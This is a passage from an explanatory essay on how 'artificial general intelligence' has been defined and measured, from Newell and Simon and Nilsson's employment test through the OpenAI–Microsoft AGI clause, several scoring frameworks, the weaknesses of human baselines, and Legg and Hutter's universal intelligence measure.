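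That last argument is no longer convincing, because trained neural networks are now a specific rival and do much more than the symbolic programs of 1976 could. One could still count the networks as symbol systems because they run on digital computers, but the hypothesis would then add little to the universality premise that a general-purpose computer can run any precisely described procedure. Newell and Simon insisted that they were claiming far more.

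Their evidence for sufficiency was incomplete even at the time. They listed separate systems for handling language, interpreting visual scenes, understanding speech and writing programs, but none had anything like the scope of human action.

### Narrow programs and the employment test

Newell and Simon described a method of picking a field that calls for intelligence and then writing a program for it. This method tends to produce narrow programs, which research funders began to prefer in the 1970s. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's science funders that AI research had not lived up to its promises, and the US Department of Defense increasingly wanted work with a clear military use. Many researchers turned to expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's rules to a single kind of problem.

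MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics, shows how well this could work. Eight outside specialists assessed advice from MYCIN and from Stanford physicians on ten cases of meningitis, without knowing the source of each recommendation. They rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, against 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of the medical faculty. This was human-level performance, meaning results at least as good as those of a stated group of people on a stated set of tasks. But the program contained almost no other knowledge. McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline for a patient with cholera. The drug would kill the bacteria, but by then the patient would have died of diarrhoea, which MYCIN was not equipped to treat.

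Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, wanted it to return to the broad aim. In 2005 he proposed the employment test, in a passage that Foresight Institute's *Robo habilis* quotes at length. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson gave a sample of 22 jobs from an American employment listing, including dishwasher, paralegal, roofer's helper, geographer, and marriage and family counsellor. He expected colleagues to protest that the test was far too difficult, and he answered by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since "humans do all of those things".

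MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) points out that Nilsson later qualified the test, requiring only that people be able to automate the jobs, whether or not they did so. Employers may keep human workers for reasons unrelated to what machines can do, and some jobs will disappear, as making buggy whips did. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, leaned towards Nilsson's test as a working definition but admitted that it was a bit unfair, since probably no single person could pass an examination for every job. The reference group, meaning the people a machine is compared with, is in effect the whole workforce.

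The employment test is about as far from the conjecture as the field's aim could move, because applying it requires no theory of intelligence. That was also part of its appeal. A group of researchers who later drew up a roadmap towards broad machine intelligence judged it practically impossible to develop a detailed scale for something as varied as human general intelligence, and adopted Nilsson's test as a pragmatic goal.

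### Where "artificial general intelligence" came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, written for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud warned that advanced AI and self-replicating factories could destabilise relations between rival powers. If a country could fully automate its military production, it could build up its forces so quickly that its rivals would feel pressure to start first. He used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or work like a brain. He was concerned with whether they could replace people, so it was natural to define them by comparison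 with people.

AI researchers adopted the term "artificial general intelligence" independently of Gubrud. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel was editing a book about programs with broad abilities and considered calling it *Real AI*, a title that would have annoyed researchers working on narrower programs. He asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, a former employee who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested this term. Peter Voss, who was also trying to build such systems, liked it too. The book appeared under that title in 2007, and annual conferences followed from 2008. Gubrud had meanwhile pointed out that he had used the phrase first.

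Goertzel, Legg and the others took the breadth of their aim from the 1955 proposal and shared its confidence that computers would be enough. They also explicitly contrasted their aim with narrow AI and emphasized transfer, the ability to apply what one has learned in one field to another. MIRI illustrates the contrast with an imaginary "Kludge AI" that combines the best narrow programs of the day. It would be superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most. People's abilities are uneven too, but unlike a person, the Kludge AI could not cope with more or less arbitrary new problems or carry over what it had learned.

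Like McCarthy, Goertzel had a theory of intelligence that did not depend on people, but he still needed human tasks to test for it. He defined general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited computational resources. The tests that he and his colleagues proposed, however, come from human life. In one, a robot goes into an ordinary American house and works out how to make coffee. In another, it enrols at a university, takes classes as other students do, and gets its degree.

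### Bold names and moving standards

The term "artificial general intelligence" openly named an ambitious goal, as "artificial intelligence" had when McCarthy coined it. Newell and Simon kept their own phrase, "complex information processing", for some years. In *The Dartmouth Conference* McCarthy wrote that people eventually accepted the importance of stating the long-term goal in the field's name, and that the organisations that resisted longest contributed little, though he was not a neutral judge because he had chosen the name. By 2002 "artificial intelligence" no longer identified the original goal, because it covered programs like MYCIN, and people who still had that goal needed another name.

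A field named after its long-term goal will often seem to be falling short. Researchers have long complained that people stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. Chess is the standard example. In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good still thought that a program of grandmaster strength would bring people very close to building a machine more intelligent than any human. MIRI quotes both predictions. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, largely by examining about 200 million positions a second. Hardly anyone concluded that machines with general intelligence were close.

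The complaint is fair if critics change the standard merely because a machine has met it, but people can also learn something from a machine's success. Strong human chess players can usually do many other things that require thought, so chess is decent evidence of a person's wider abilities. Deep Blue could only play chess, which showed that chess is poor evidence of a machine's wider abilities. Newell, Shaw and Simon had warned that there might be some trick to chess that was to human thought what the wheel is to the human leg, very effective but uninformative about how people do it, though they saw no sign of one.

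MIRI gives the driverless car as a similar example. An AI researcher in the 1960s might well have taken such a car as proof of general intelligence, since it has to act on its own, at speed, in the real world. Google's engineers got theirs to work partly by mapping almost every road in precise detail beforehand. These examples come from a handful of predictions by prominent researchers, so they do not show how opinion as a whole has changed. But they help explain why the field's aim moved from particular tasks to breadth, since a trick that works for one task is unlikely to work for hundreds of unrelated ones.

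### AGI in a charter and a contract

The aim gained legal and financial consequences when companies adopted it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is close to Nilsson's test, but it requires machines to outperform people, not just do their jobs acceptably, and "most" work is enough. The charter does not specify who would decide whether a system met the definition, or how.

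That became a practical problem in 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI. OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows this exclusion through the later agreements. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that under a 2023 agreement between the companies, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, a total of about $100 billion.

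Profit is easier to check than a comparison with human workers, but it is a poor measure of general intelligence. A narrow system that designed lucrative drugs might pass a profit test, while a system that could do every job might fail if competition kept its price low. A profit test also omits the comparison with people, which has been the standard since 1956.

Microsoft and OpenAI revised the arrangement in October 2025. Under the new terms (OpenAI, 2025), an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The declaration would also matter less, since Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models made after AGI. But Microsoft's exclusive rights and the companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last only until AGI. Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified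 AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed.

Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of the terms that depended on AGI. The amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April makes Microsoft's licence non-exclusive immediately and keeps it in force through 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported this as fact. The published terms support this for exclusivity and the payments, but they do not establish what happened to Microsoft's access to research methods. *Microsoft Gives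 Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) described another revision in July, but the loss of exclusivity it describes was already part of the April terms.

AGI is still part of OpenAI's stated mission. The day before the April amendment, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, repeated in *Our principles* (2026) that the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. He did not define AGI there, and he wrote more about who should control AI than about when it will match people. In *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), heise online summed up the change as "Less AGI, more power question".

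## What matching human performance across many fields means

OpenAI's charter compares AGI with "humans" at "most economically valuable work", but it does not specify which humans or how to count the work. Any claim that a machine matches people leaves similar choices open. If a company announces that its system translates as well as people do, it might mean that the system handles menus as well as an average bilingual adult, or contracts as well as a professional translator. To check the claim, someone has to settle:

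- the tasks, such as menus or contracts
- the reference group, such as bilingual adults or professionals
- the level, such as beating half of that group or nearly all of it
- the rule for combining scores, since the system may be excellent at French and useless at Thai
- the conditions, such as time limits and whether either side may use a dictionary
- the reliability, meaning how consistently the system has to repeat the result

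Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, puts several of these choices into a formula. Let τ be a task, μ the mix of tasks (the probability of drawing each one), B the budget of time, computing power and tools, and Π(τ, A; B) the score of system A on the task. One measure of generality is the average score over the mix:

G(A) = E_{τ∼μ}[Π(τ, A; B)]

Another measure is the highest score the system reaches on all but a fraction δ of the tasks. A system that scores 100 on nine tasks in ten and 0 on the tenth averages 90. On this measure, it scores 100 if δ is 10%, but 0 if δ is 5%. Small changes in the mix of tasks can matter just as much. If the rules allow failure on 10% of tasks and the system fails on exactly 10%, it no longer qualifies once the mix contains slightly more of the tasks it fails.

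### Breadth and level

Machines vary in both their level of performance and the breadth of tasks they can do. A pocket calculator multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more accurately than any person, but it can only do arithmetic. The first version of ChatGPT could write a short essay, draft simple code and discuss almost any subject, but it often made mistakes, even in arithmetic.

In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGI, because they could do a wide range of tasks in several languages and learn new tasks from a few examples. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues disagreed in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They thought that a model's breadth should not count for much if its code or mathematics is not reliably correct.

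Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded AI systems separately on breadth and level. A system is either narrow or general, and it has a level from 0 to 5. At level 1 ("emerging"), it is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Levels 2, 3 and 4 ("competent", "expert" and "virtuoso") require it to reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, and at level 5 it outperforms everyone. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, including learning new ones. In September 2023 they put ChatGPT at level 1, because it was competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks.

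*Levels of AGI* (2023) puts the calculator at level 0, "No AI", although a calculator's arithmetic would place it at level 5. That grade reflects a judgement about what counts as AI and has little to do with performance. The paper also has only two grades of breadth, narrow and general, which is rather few given how much systems can vary in the range of things they do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses several levels of generality.

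### Four definitions compared

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a single target for an AGI, which must "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Versatility here means breadth of ability, and proficiency means level of ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a successor to Google DeepMind's levels that gives a system a separate result for each of ten faculties, including perception, attention, learning and social cognition.

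| Definition | Tasks | Reference group | Level | Combining rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Economically valuable work | "Humans" | Outperform them | Most of the work |
| Morris and colleagues | Cognitive tasks that people value | Adults with the relevant skill | Five grades above "No AI" | The grade reached on most tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten abilities from human testing | Well-educated adults | Proficient in every ability | Average, with 100% as AGI |
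| Burnell and colleagues | Ten cognitive faculties | Adults with at least an upper secondary education | Percentile in each faculty | None: a profile |

An advantage of the charter's choice of tasks is that one can try to measure economic value. But Morris and colleagues pointed out that some tasks that require intelligence have no clear price. Like Nilsson when he qualified the employment test, they wanted a definition to depend on what a system could do, whether or not anyone uses it. It is also unclear whether the charter covers physical work. Morris and colleagues guessed that it does not, because OpenAI had closed its robotics research division in 2021. Neither their definition nor that of Hendrycks and colleagues requires physical skills, but Burnell and colleagues include control of a body or robot in one of their faculties.

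What counts as "most", a word that appears in two of the definitions, depends on how one divides work into tasks. Suppose a system passes five tasks out of ten. If someone splits one of the passed tasks, say arithmetic, into addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, the system now passes eight out of thirteen, which is most of them, without having improved. Weighting tasks by their economic value avoids this problem, but then the weights change with wages and prices.

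Morris and colleagues compare a system with skilled adults separately for each task, so a competent AGI has to match the median translator at translation and the median programmer at programming. This standard is more demanding than it looks, because no single person meets it across most tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoid this problem by choosing abilities that well-educated people often have, rather than the combined skills of all such people.

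Burnell and colleagues use the same sample of people for every faculty, but even being above the median in all ten faculties is a stricter standard than it sounds, because a typical person would not meet it. A system that does meet it beats half the sample in each faculty, though not the same half each time. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all ten. People who do well in one tend to do well in others, so the real share is larger. If every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a normal distribution, it would be one in eleven.

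### Ten abilities from a theory of test scores

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on human test scores. Its main method is factor analysis. Imagine that several hundred people take a vocabulary test, a reading test, and two spatial tests that involve rotating shapes and folding patterns in the mind. The two verbal tests have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, and so do the two spatial tests, but the correlation between any verbal test and any spatial one is only 0.4. Factor analysis explains this pattern by treating each score as a sum of a few hidden quantities:

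score = a × g + b × f + error

Here g is a general ability that affects all four tests, while f is a verbal ability for the first two and a separate spatial ability for the other two. If all the quantities are standardized and independent, the correlation between a verbal and a spatial test is a², and the correlation between two tests of the same kind is a² + b². The numbers above therefore give a² = 0.4 and b² = 0.3.

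With many more tests, the analysis produces a hierarchy with general intelligence, or g, at the top. Below it are broad abilities such as visual processing, and below those are dozens of narrow ones such as induction, which is finding the rule behind a set of examples. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten components, each worth ten points out of a hundred, and divided those points among narrower abilities. Reasoning, for example, has two points for deduction, four for induction, two for working out what other people believe, one for planning, and one for adapting to an unstated rule.

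Many of the tasks are easy for people. One is to name the letter missing from "do_r". Another is to judge whether Mary, who picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket, is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. The definition describes kinds of task and has no fixed set of questions, so evaluators can use the best tests available and reword any questions that may have been in a model's training data. However, two evaluators may give the same model different scores.

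The theory provides the list of abilities but not their weights. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted them equally to favour breadth, and accepted that other weights could be reasonable. The theory also does not say that the ten scores should be added up. In psychology, general intelligence is g, which researchers infer from how scores vary together across people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that the debate about AGI has largely ignored this literature. Hendrycks and colleagues used it but replaced g with a total of the ten scores.

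That was probably sensible, because factor analysis describes how people differ from one another, and the same patterns may not hold for machines. Someone who is good at calculus can almost always remember yesterday's conversation, so we can infer something about a person's memory from a calculus test, but we have to test a machine's memory separately.

### GPT-5's scores

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, out of ten on each ability.

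| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction, adapting to unstated rules |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, images and video |
| Memory storage | 0 | 0 | Retaining any new information |
| Memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Making up facts |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning a scene |
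| Hearing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm, music |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything but reading, writing and sums |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

GPT-5's ten scores average 5.7 out of ten, or 57%. The scores date from 2025, and OpenAI has since replaced the model. As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on the definition's website.

The profile is uneven, which the average doesn't show. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage, which includes tasks such as summarising the ending of a novel draft that the user shared the day before. Because the total could mislead, Hendrycks and colleagues recommended reporting the whole profile. They wrote that a system with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would be severely limited by a form of amnesia.

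### Which rule for combining scores is right?

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the average itself, because it lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Fourati considers a family of means with an adjustable exponent p:

M_p = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

A smaller p gives more weight to low scores. For two scores of 90 and 10, p = 1 gives the ordinary average, 50. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n scores), which is 30. At p = −1, the result is the harmonic mean, 18. As p falls further, the result approaches the lower score, 10.

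GPT-5's geometric mean is 0 because it scored zero on memory storage, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. For a less drastic summary, Fourati averaged M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gave 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

Fourati's table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%, but only because the calculation replaces zeros with one-millionth. Using one-billionth instead would give about 8%. The 24% figure is less sensitive to this choice and would be about 22% with a true zero. Fourati also started from a slightly different total for GPT-5, 58%.

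The case for a strict rule is that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning uses working memory, and learning requires a way to store what is learned, so a failure in one ability can limit the whole system. Fourati also notes that the stricter scores are close to the models' results on hard reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5 solved between 10% and 18% of one such benchmark, depending on the version, and GPT-4 solved about 6% of another. This is weak evidence because it comes from only two models tested on different benchmarks, and a benchmark's designers can raise or lower the percentages by choosing easier or harder questions.

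Strict rules can also give badly wrong results for people. A deaf mathematician might score 0 for hearing, and the geometric mean would make that person's general intelligence score 0 too. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. So a strict rule should apply only to essential abilities, and the formula cannot be used to identify them.

The overall score also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. GPT-5 got 7 out of 10 for reasoning despite getting zero for adapting to an unstated rule, because that part is worth only one point. When Fourati applied a weighted geometric mean to the parts of reasoning, the score fell from 70% to 19%, or to about 5% with equal weights.

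The right way to combine scores from different fields depends on how the result will be used. If a company can send each task to whichever system does it best, one system's failure at music does little harm, and an average weighted by how often each task comes up is reasonable. If a system has to do a whole job alone, its weakest essential ability matters more. A claim to match people across many fields is closer to the second case, because a complete failure in an important field contradicts it, however good the other results are.

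A pass mark for each essential ability is a better test of whether a machine matches human performance across many fields than any kind of mean. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a rule of this type, which groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and social interaction, takes a system's worst result in each, and requires all of these results to reach a threshold. Means are still useful for tracking progress, because a pass mark shows no improvement until the system reaches it.

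Fourati also applied the method to 17 published benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67%. The ordinary average of the same results is 72%, so the two methods give similar figures when no score is close to zero. But the 67% can't be compared directly with GPT-5's 24%, because the 17 benchmarks do not cover lasting memory.

### Tools, time and repeated attempts

Burnell and colleagues propose testing people and machines with the same instructions and tools. Otherwise, a test can measure the wrong thing. For example, if a system can search the internet during a history test, the result shows how well it searches, and a fair comparison has to let people search too. They also want to measure speed, because a system that books a flight in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours.

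They prefer to test the whole product, including any built-in tools, because outsiders often cannot separate the tools from the model. Awkwardly, this means the same model counts as more intelligent when someone connects it to better software, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

Hendrycks and colleagues are more suspicious of such aids. They call it a "contortion" when a system uses one strength to hide a weakness. For example, a model that cannot store new memories may reread a very long record of earlier conversations each time, and a model may search the internet to make up for unreliable recall of facts.

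If machines are judged by their behaviour, a workaround that succeeds should count. Hendrycks and colleagues' better argument is that this workaround, rereading, eventually fails because it takes a lot of computation and does not scale to tasks that build up information over days or weeks. If they are right, a test that lasts for weeks can reveal the weakness, and there is no need to ban the workaround.

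The comparison needs a separate rule for reliability, because a language model can give very different answers to the same question on different attempts. If a model solves a problem 80% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.2⁵, or more than 99.9%, but the chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. An evaluator who reports only one of these numbers can make the model look nearly perfect or rather poor. People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison also needs to measure how consistent they are.

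### How well researchers measure people

Researchers often measure human performance badly or not at all when they compare machines with people. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed language-model benchmarks and found that 146 papers included a human baseline (results for people on the same task) and 305 did not. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) found that a surprising number of tests of "human-like" performance used no human data.

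It also compared people's judgements with the official answers in several common benchmarks and found that they often disagreed. For example, people had to judge whether the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is supportive. On questions like this, a model can lose points for giving the same answer that many people would.

When researchers do test people, they often test whoever is easy to recruit, such as graduate students, colleagues or online workers, according to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that reviews of human baselines have found studies that used small groups, gave people and machines different questions, or included no estimate of uncertainty. Burnell and colleagues cite the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues among efforts that lack a robust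 comparison with people. A score of 100% under that definition represents someone who has mastered everything on its list, which many adults with a degree have not.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build and improve AI agents, includes a human baseline and says this is rare for benchmarks of its kind. Two people attempted each task, with a flexible limit of four hours. With so few people, the baseline could easily be unrepresentative, since two people picked at random from a large group have a one-in-four chance of both being below the group's median. The AI agent scored below the better of the two people on most tasks, but the participants could use an AI assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model they were competing against.

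*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used a much larger set of human results, with more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The participants were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They completed 236 of 249 attempts at the shorter tasks but only 286 of 558 at the longer ones. A machine that succeeded in 60% of attempts at the longer tasks would have outperformed this highly skilled group while still failing 40% of the time. Calling it "human-level" would be accurate but could easily give the wrong impression of its reliability.

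Better reporting would solve part of the problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, recommends that developers state how many people took part in any human comparison, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the model's. Developers who made no human comparison should explain why.

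### Does "human-level" mean anything definite?

Some critics think that better measurement cannot save the standard, because there is nothing definite to measure. Their argument has three steps:

1. A claim about how well a system performs is definite only if it fixes the tasks, the reference group, the combining rule and the conditions.
2. "Human-level" fixes none of these, because people differ in ability, education, culture and access to tools, and no list of tasks is the standard one.
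3. So "human-level" names no definite property, and anyone who wants to announce human-level AI can choose the tasks and people that make it true.

Majumdar makes the first two points and calls the comparison with people "sociological". Aguilera Briones (2026) focuses more on the third in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, and tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on levels of capability, human psychological tests or learning efficiency did not, and the claim could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so another judge might disagree with some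 of the results.

The range of AGI definitions in use supports the critics. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) collects a sample. One requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to human intelligence, while another requires a machine to be better than the smartest humans at all human cognitive skills.

But the first step sets too strict a standard. "Tall" has no exact boundary and means different things for children and for basketball players, yet a man of 210 centimetres is tall and a man of 150 is not. "Human-level across many fields" also has clear cases. A calculator does not qualify under any reasonable choice of tasks and of people to compare it with. A system above the 99th percentile of educated adults in all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties would qualify under nearly every choice. The choices matter for systems in between, such as GPT-5,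 which was excellent at mathematics but could not remember a conversation from the day before.

People can also make a vague concept more precise for a particular purpose, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication. Romero and colleagues give the example of the metre, which was first defined using the distance between the North Pole and the equator. This definition was a convention, not a discovery about length, and it worked because everyone used the same one.

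They propose a similar convention for ability. If a fraction p of the world's population can solve a problem, its difficulty is L = −log_B(p), where B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a problem that one person in ten can solve is at level 1, and a problem that one in a thousand can solve is at level 3. A machine's level would then describe its ability relative to the world's population, regardless of who took the test.

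Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population on these problems, so Romero and colleagues asked language models to estimate p from the results of smaller groups. They checked the method by having the models predict a full sample's success rates from those of one subgroup, such as younger people. On one set of reasoning tests, the predictions were off by three or four percentage points on average. On an international school test, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and the subgroups' own results tracked the full sample better than the models' predictions did. The convention is reasonable, but this way of calculating p is not yet dependable.

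Majumdar's second argument is that people are not general in any formal sense, because they fail at tasks such as large-scale arithmetic. This is true, but it does little to weaken the standard, which uses the range of things people can do as a target and doesn't assume they can do everything. The result that a small change in the mix of tasks can make a system lose its status also does little to weaken it, because people would lose theirs too if the tasks shifted towards ten-digit multiplication. Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI are undefined until someone states the tasks, the measure and the resources, which leaves open that they can be true or false once someone does.

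The third step is harder to answer, because vagueness does help people who want a particular verdict. Burnell and colleagues propose keeping the test tasks private and having an independent party check both the tasks and the results. This would stop a developer from choosing tasks after seeing the scores, but it would not settle which abilities belong on the list. Aguilera Briones compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts. These terms both describe and praise, so people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether a term applies. For example, further tests of GPT-5 would not settle whether a mind without lasting memory can be general, because two people could accept every number in its profile and still disagree about that.

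## Measures of intelligence that do not start from people

Even if everyone agreed on the tasks, the reference group and the scoring rule, human performance might be the wrong standard for machines. Critics object that human abilities are an odd assortment, that nothing special happens at the human level, and that aiming for that level will lead the field to build machines that take people's jobs. Some researchers have tried to define intelligence with as little reference to people as possible.

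### Why people might be the wrong measure

Evolution shaped human abilities for survival, so they are uneven. Walking across a cluttered room feels easy but is hard to program, while chess feels hard but turned out to be much easier for computers. This contrast is called Moravec's paradox. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, take it as a sign that people find a task easy because their survival depended on it, not because it is simple. Some animals are much better than people at other tasks, such as finding their way by echoes, and an intelligence test based on the abilities of bats would probably include echolocation.

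The usual reply is that people are the only agreed example of general intelligence. ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation that runs AI benchmarks, calls them "our only proof point of general intelligence" in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. This is a good reason to start with people, because any measure has to give sensible results for the cases everyone recognises. But a single example cannot show which of its features are essential. Someone who had seen only one aircraft, a biplane, might conclude that flight requires two pairs of wings.

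Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, considers the human level "an arbitrary point", as Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). On many scales that seems right. A chess program gets stronger with faster hardware and passes the world champion without any change in how it plays. But an arbitrary point can still matter. Architects need to know human height, which is also arbitrary, to design doors, and employers need to know whether a machine does a job as well as the people who do it now.

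*Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) repeats an older complaint that "human-level" unfairly assumes a single dimension. It compares the problem to assessing crows and octopuses, whose lives make very different demands on them, and recommends a profile of abilities instead. The objection is fair for a single score, but Burnell and colleagues already avoid it by reporting ten separate results.

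The economist Erik Brynjolfsson was more worried about how the human standard affects society. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argued that a machine that imitates workers can replace them, which lowers their wages and bargaining power and enriches the machine's owners. A machine that does what people cannot do tends to make their work more valuable, because they are still needed to use it. Brynjolfsson thought researchers, managers and governments all had too much reason to prefer replacement. For example, American law taxes income from capital more lightly than wages. He also thought imitation was an unambitious aim. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time, people would have had plenty of pottery and tunics but no vaccines or aeroplanes.

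However, researchers can compare machines with people without aiming to replace people. Anyone who fears that machines will displace paralegals needs to know how well machines do paralegals' work. Brynjolfsson himself later helped to write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. A machine that can do a job can also help someone with it. Goertzel told Musser that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, does nothing he could not do himself, but that it is faster and he gets more done. Brynjolfsson's argument is stronger against a company's goal than against a researcher's measure. For example, a system that met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter could replace most workers.

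### Rewards across all possible environments

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They started from people in one respect, because they collected experts' informal definitions of human intelligence. They condensed these into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then defined each part of that phrase mathematically.

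An environment, in their sense, is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and a numerical reward. A game of chess is an environment that might give a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. V(π, μ) is the total reward that an agent π can expect in an environment μ, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment that a computer can simulate. K(μ) is the complexity of environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

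Suppose there are only three environments. Each lasts 100 turns, and on each turn the agent presses a left or right button and earns 0.01 if it is correct. One agent always presses left. The other tries both buttons and learns from the results, so it misses some reward at the start. The complexities here are invented, and real ones would be larger.

| Correct button | Complexity | Weight | Always left | Learner |
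|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left every time | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Left and right in turn | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Left on prime-numbered turns, otherwise right | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Universal intelligence | | | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The learner comes out ahead because it does fairly well everywhere, and nothing in the calculation refers to people.

Nobody can compute this measure exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest one for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and the halting problem makes this impossible in general because some of those programs may run forever. Researchers can only approximate the measure, for example by testing agents on a sample of environments. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's proposed "anytime" test does this with interactive environments generated by a fixed procedure, and it can accommodate agents of very different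 speeds and abilities. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) includes it in a long list of tests for general intelligence.

A worse problem is that complexity depends on the programming language. Suppose a second language has a very short command for "the same every time", so that the three complexities are 1, 5 and 6 bits. The weights become 1/2, 1/32 and 1/64. The agent that always presses left now scores 0.52 and the learner 0.49, so the ranking has reversed although neither agent has changed.

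Complexities measured in two programming languages differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. But a difference of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any agent a computer can run, there is a language in which its universal intelligence is arbitrarily close to the maximum. One could require a natural programming language, but people would have to judge which languages are natural.

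The weights also make most of ordinary life almost irrelevant. A program that simulates a kitchen would surely need more than 1,000 bits, so success there would have a weight of less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. A defender can reply that an agent that does well in all the simple environments must be very good at learning, and so would learn to cook too. That is plausible for an agent with unlimited computing power, which the definition allows, but real agents might do well in simple environments by methods that are far too slow for a kitchen.

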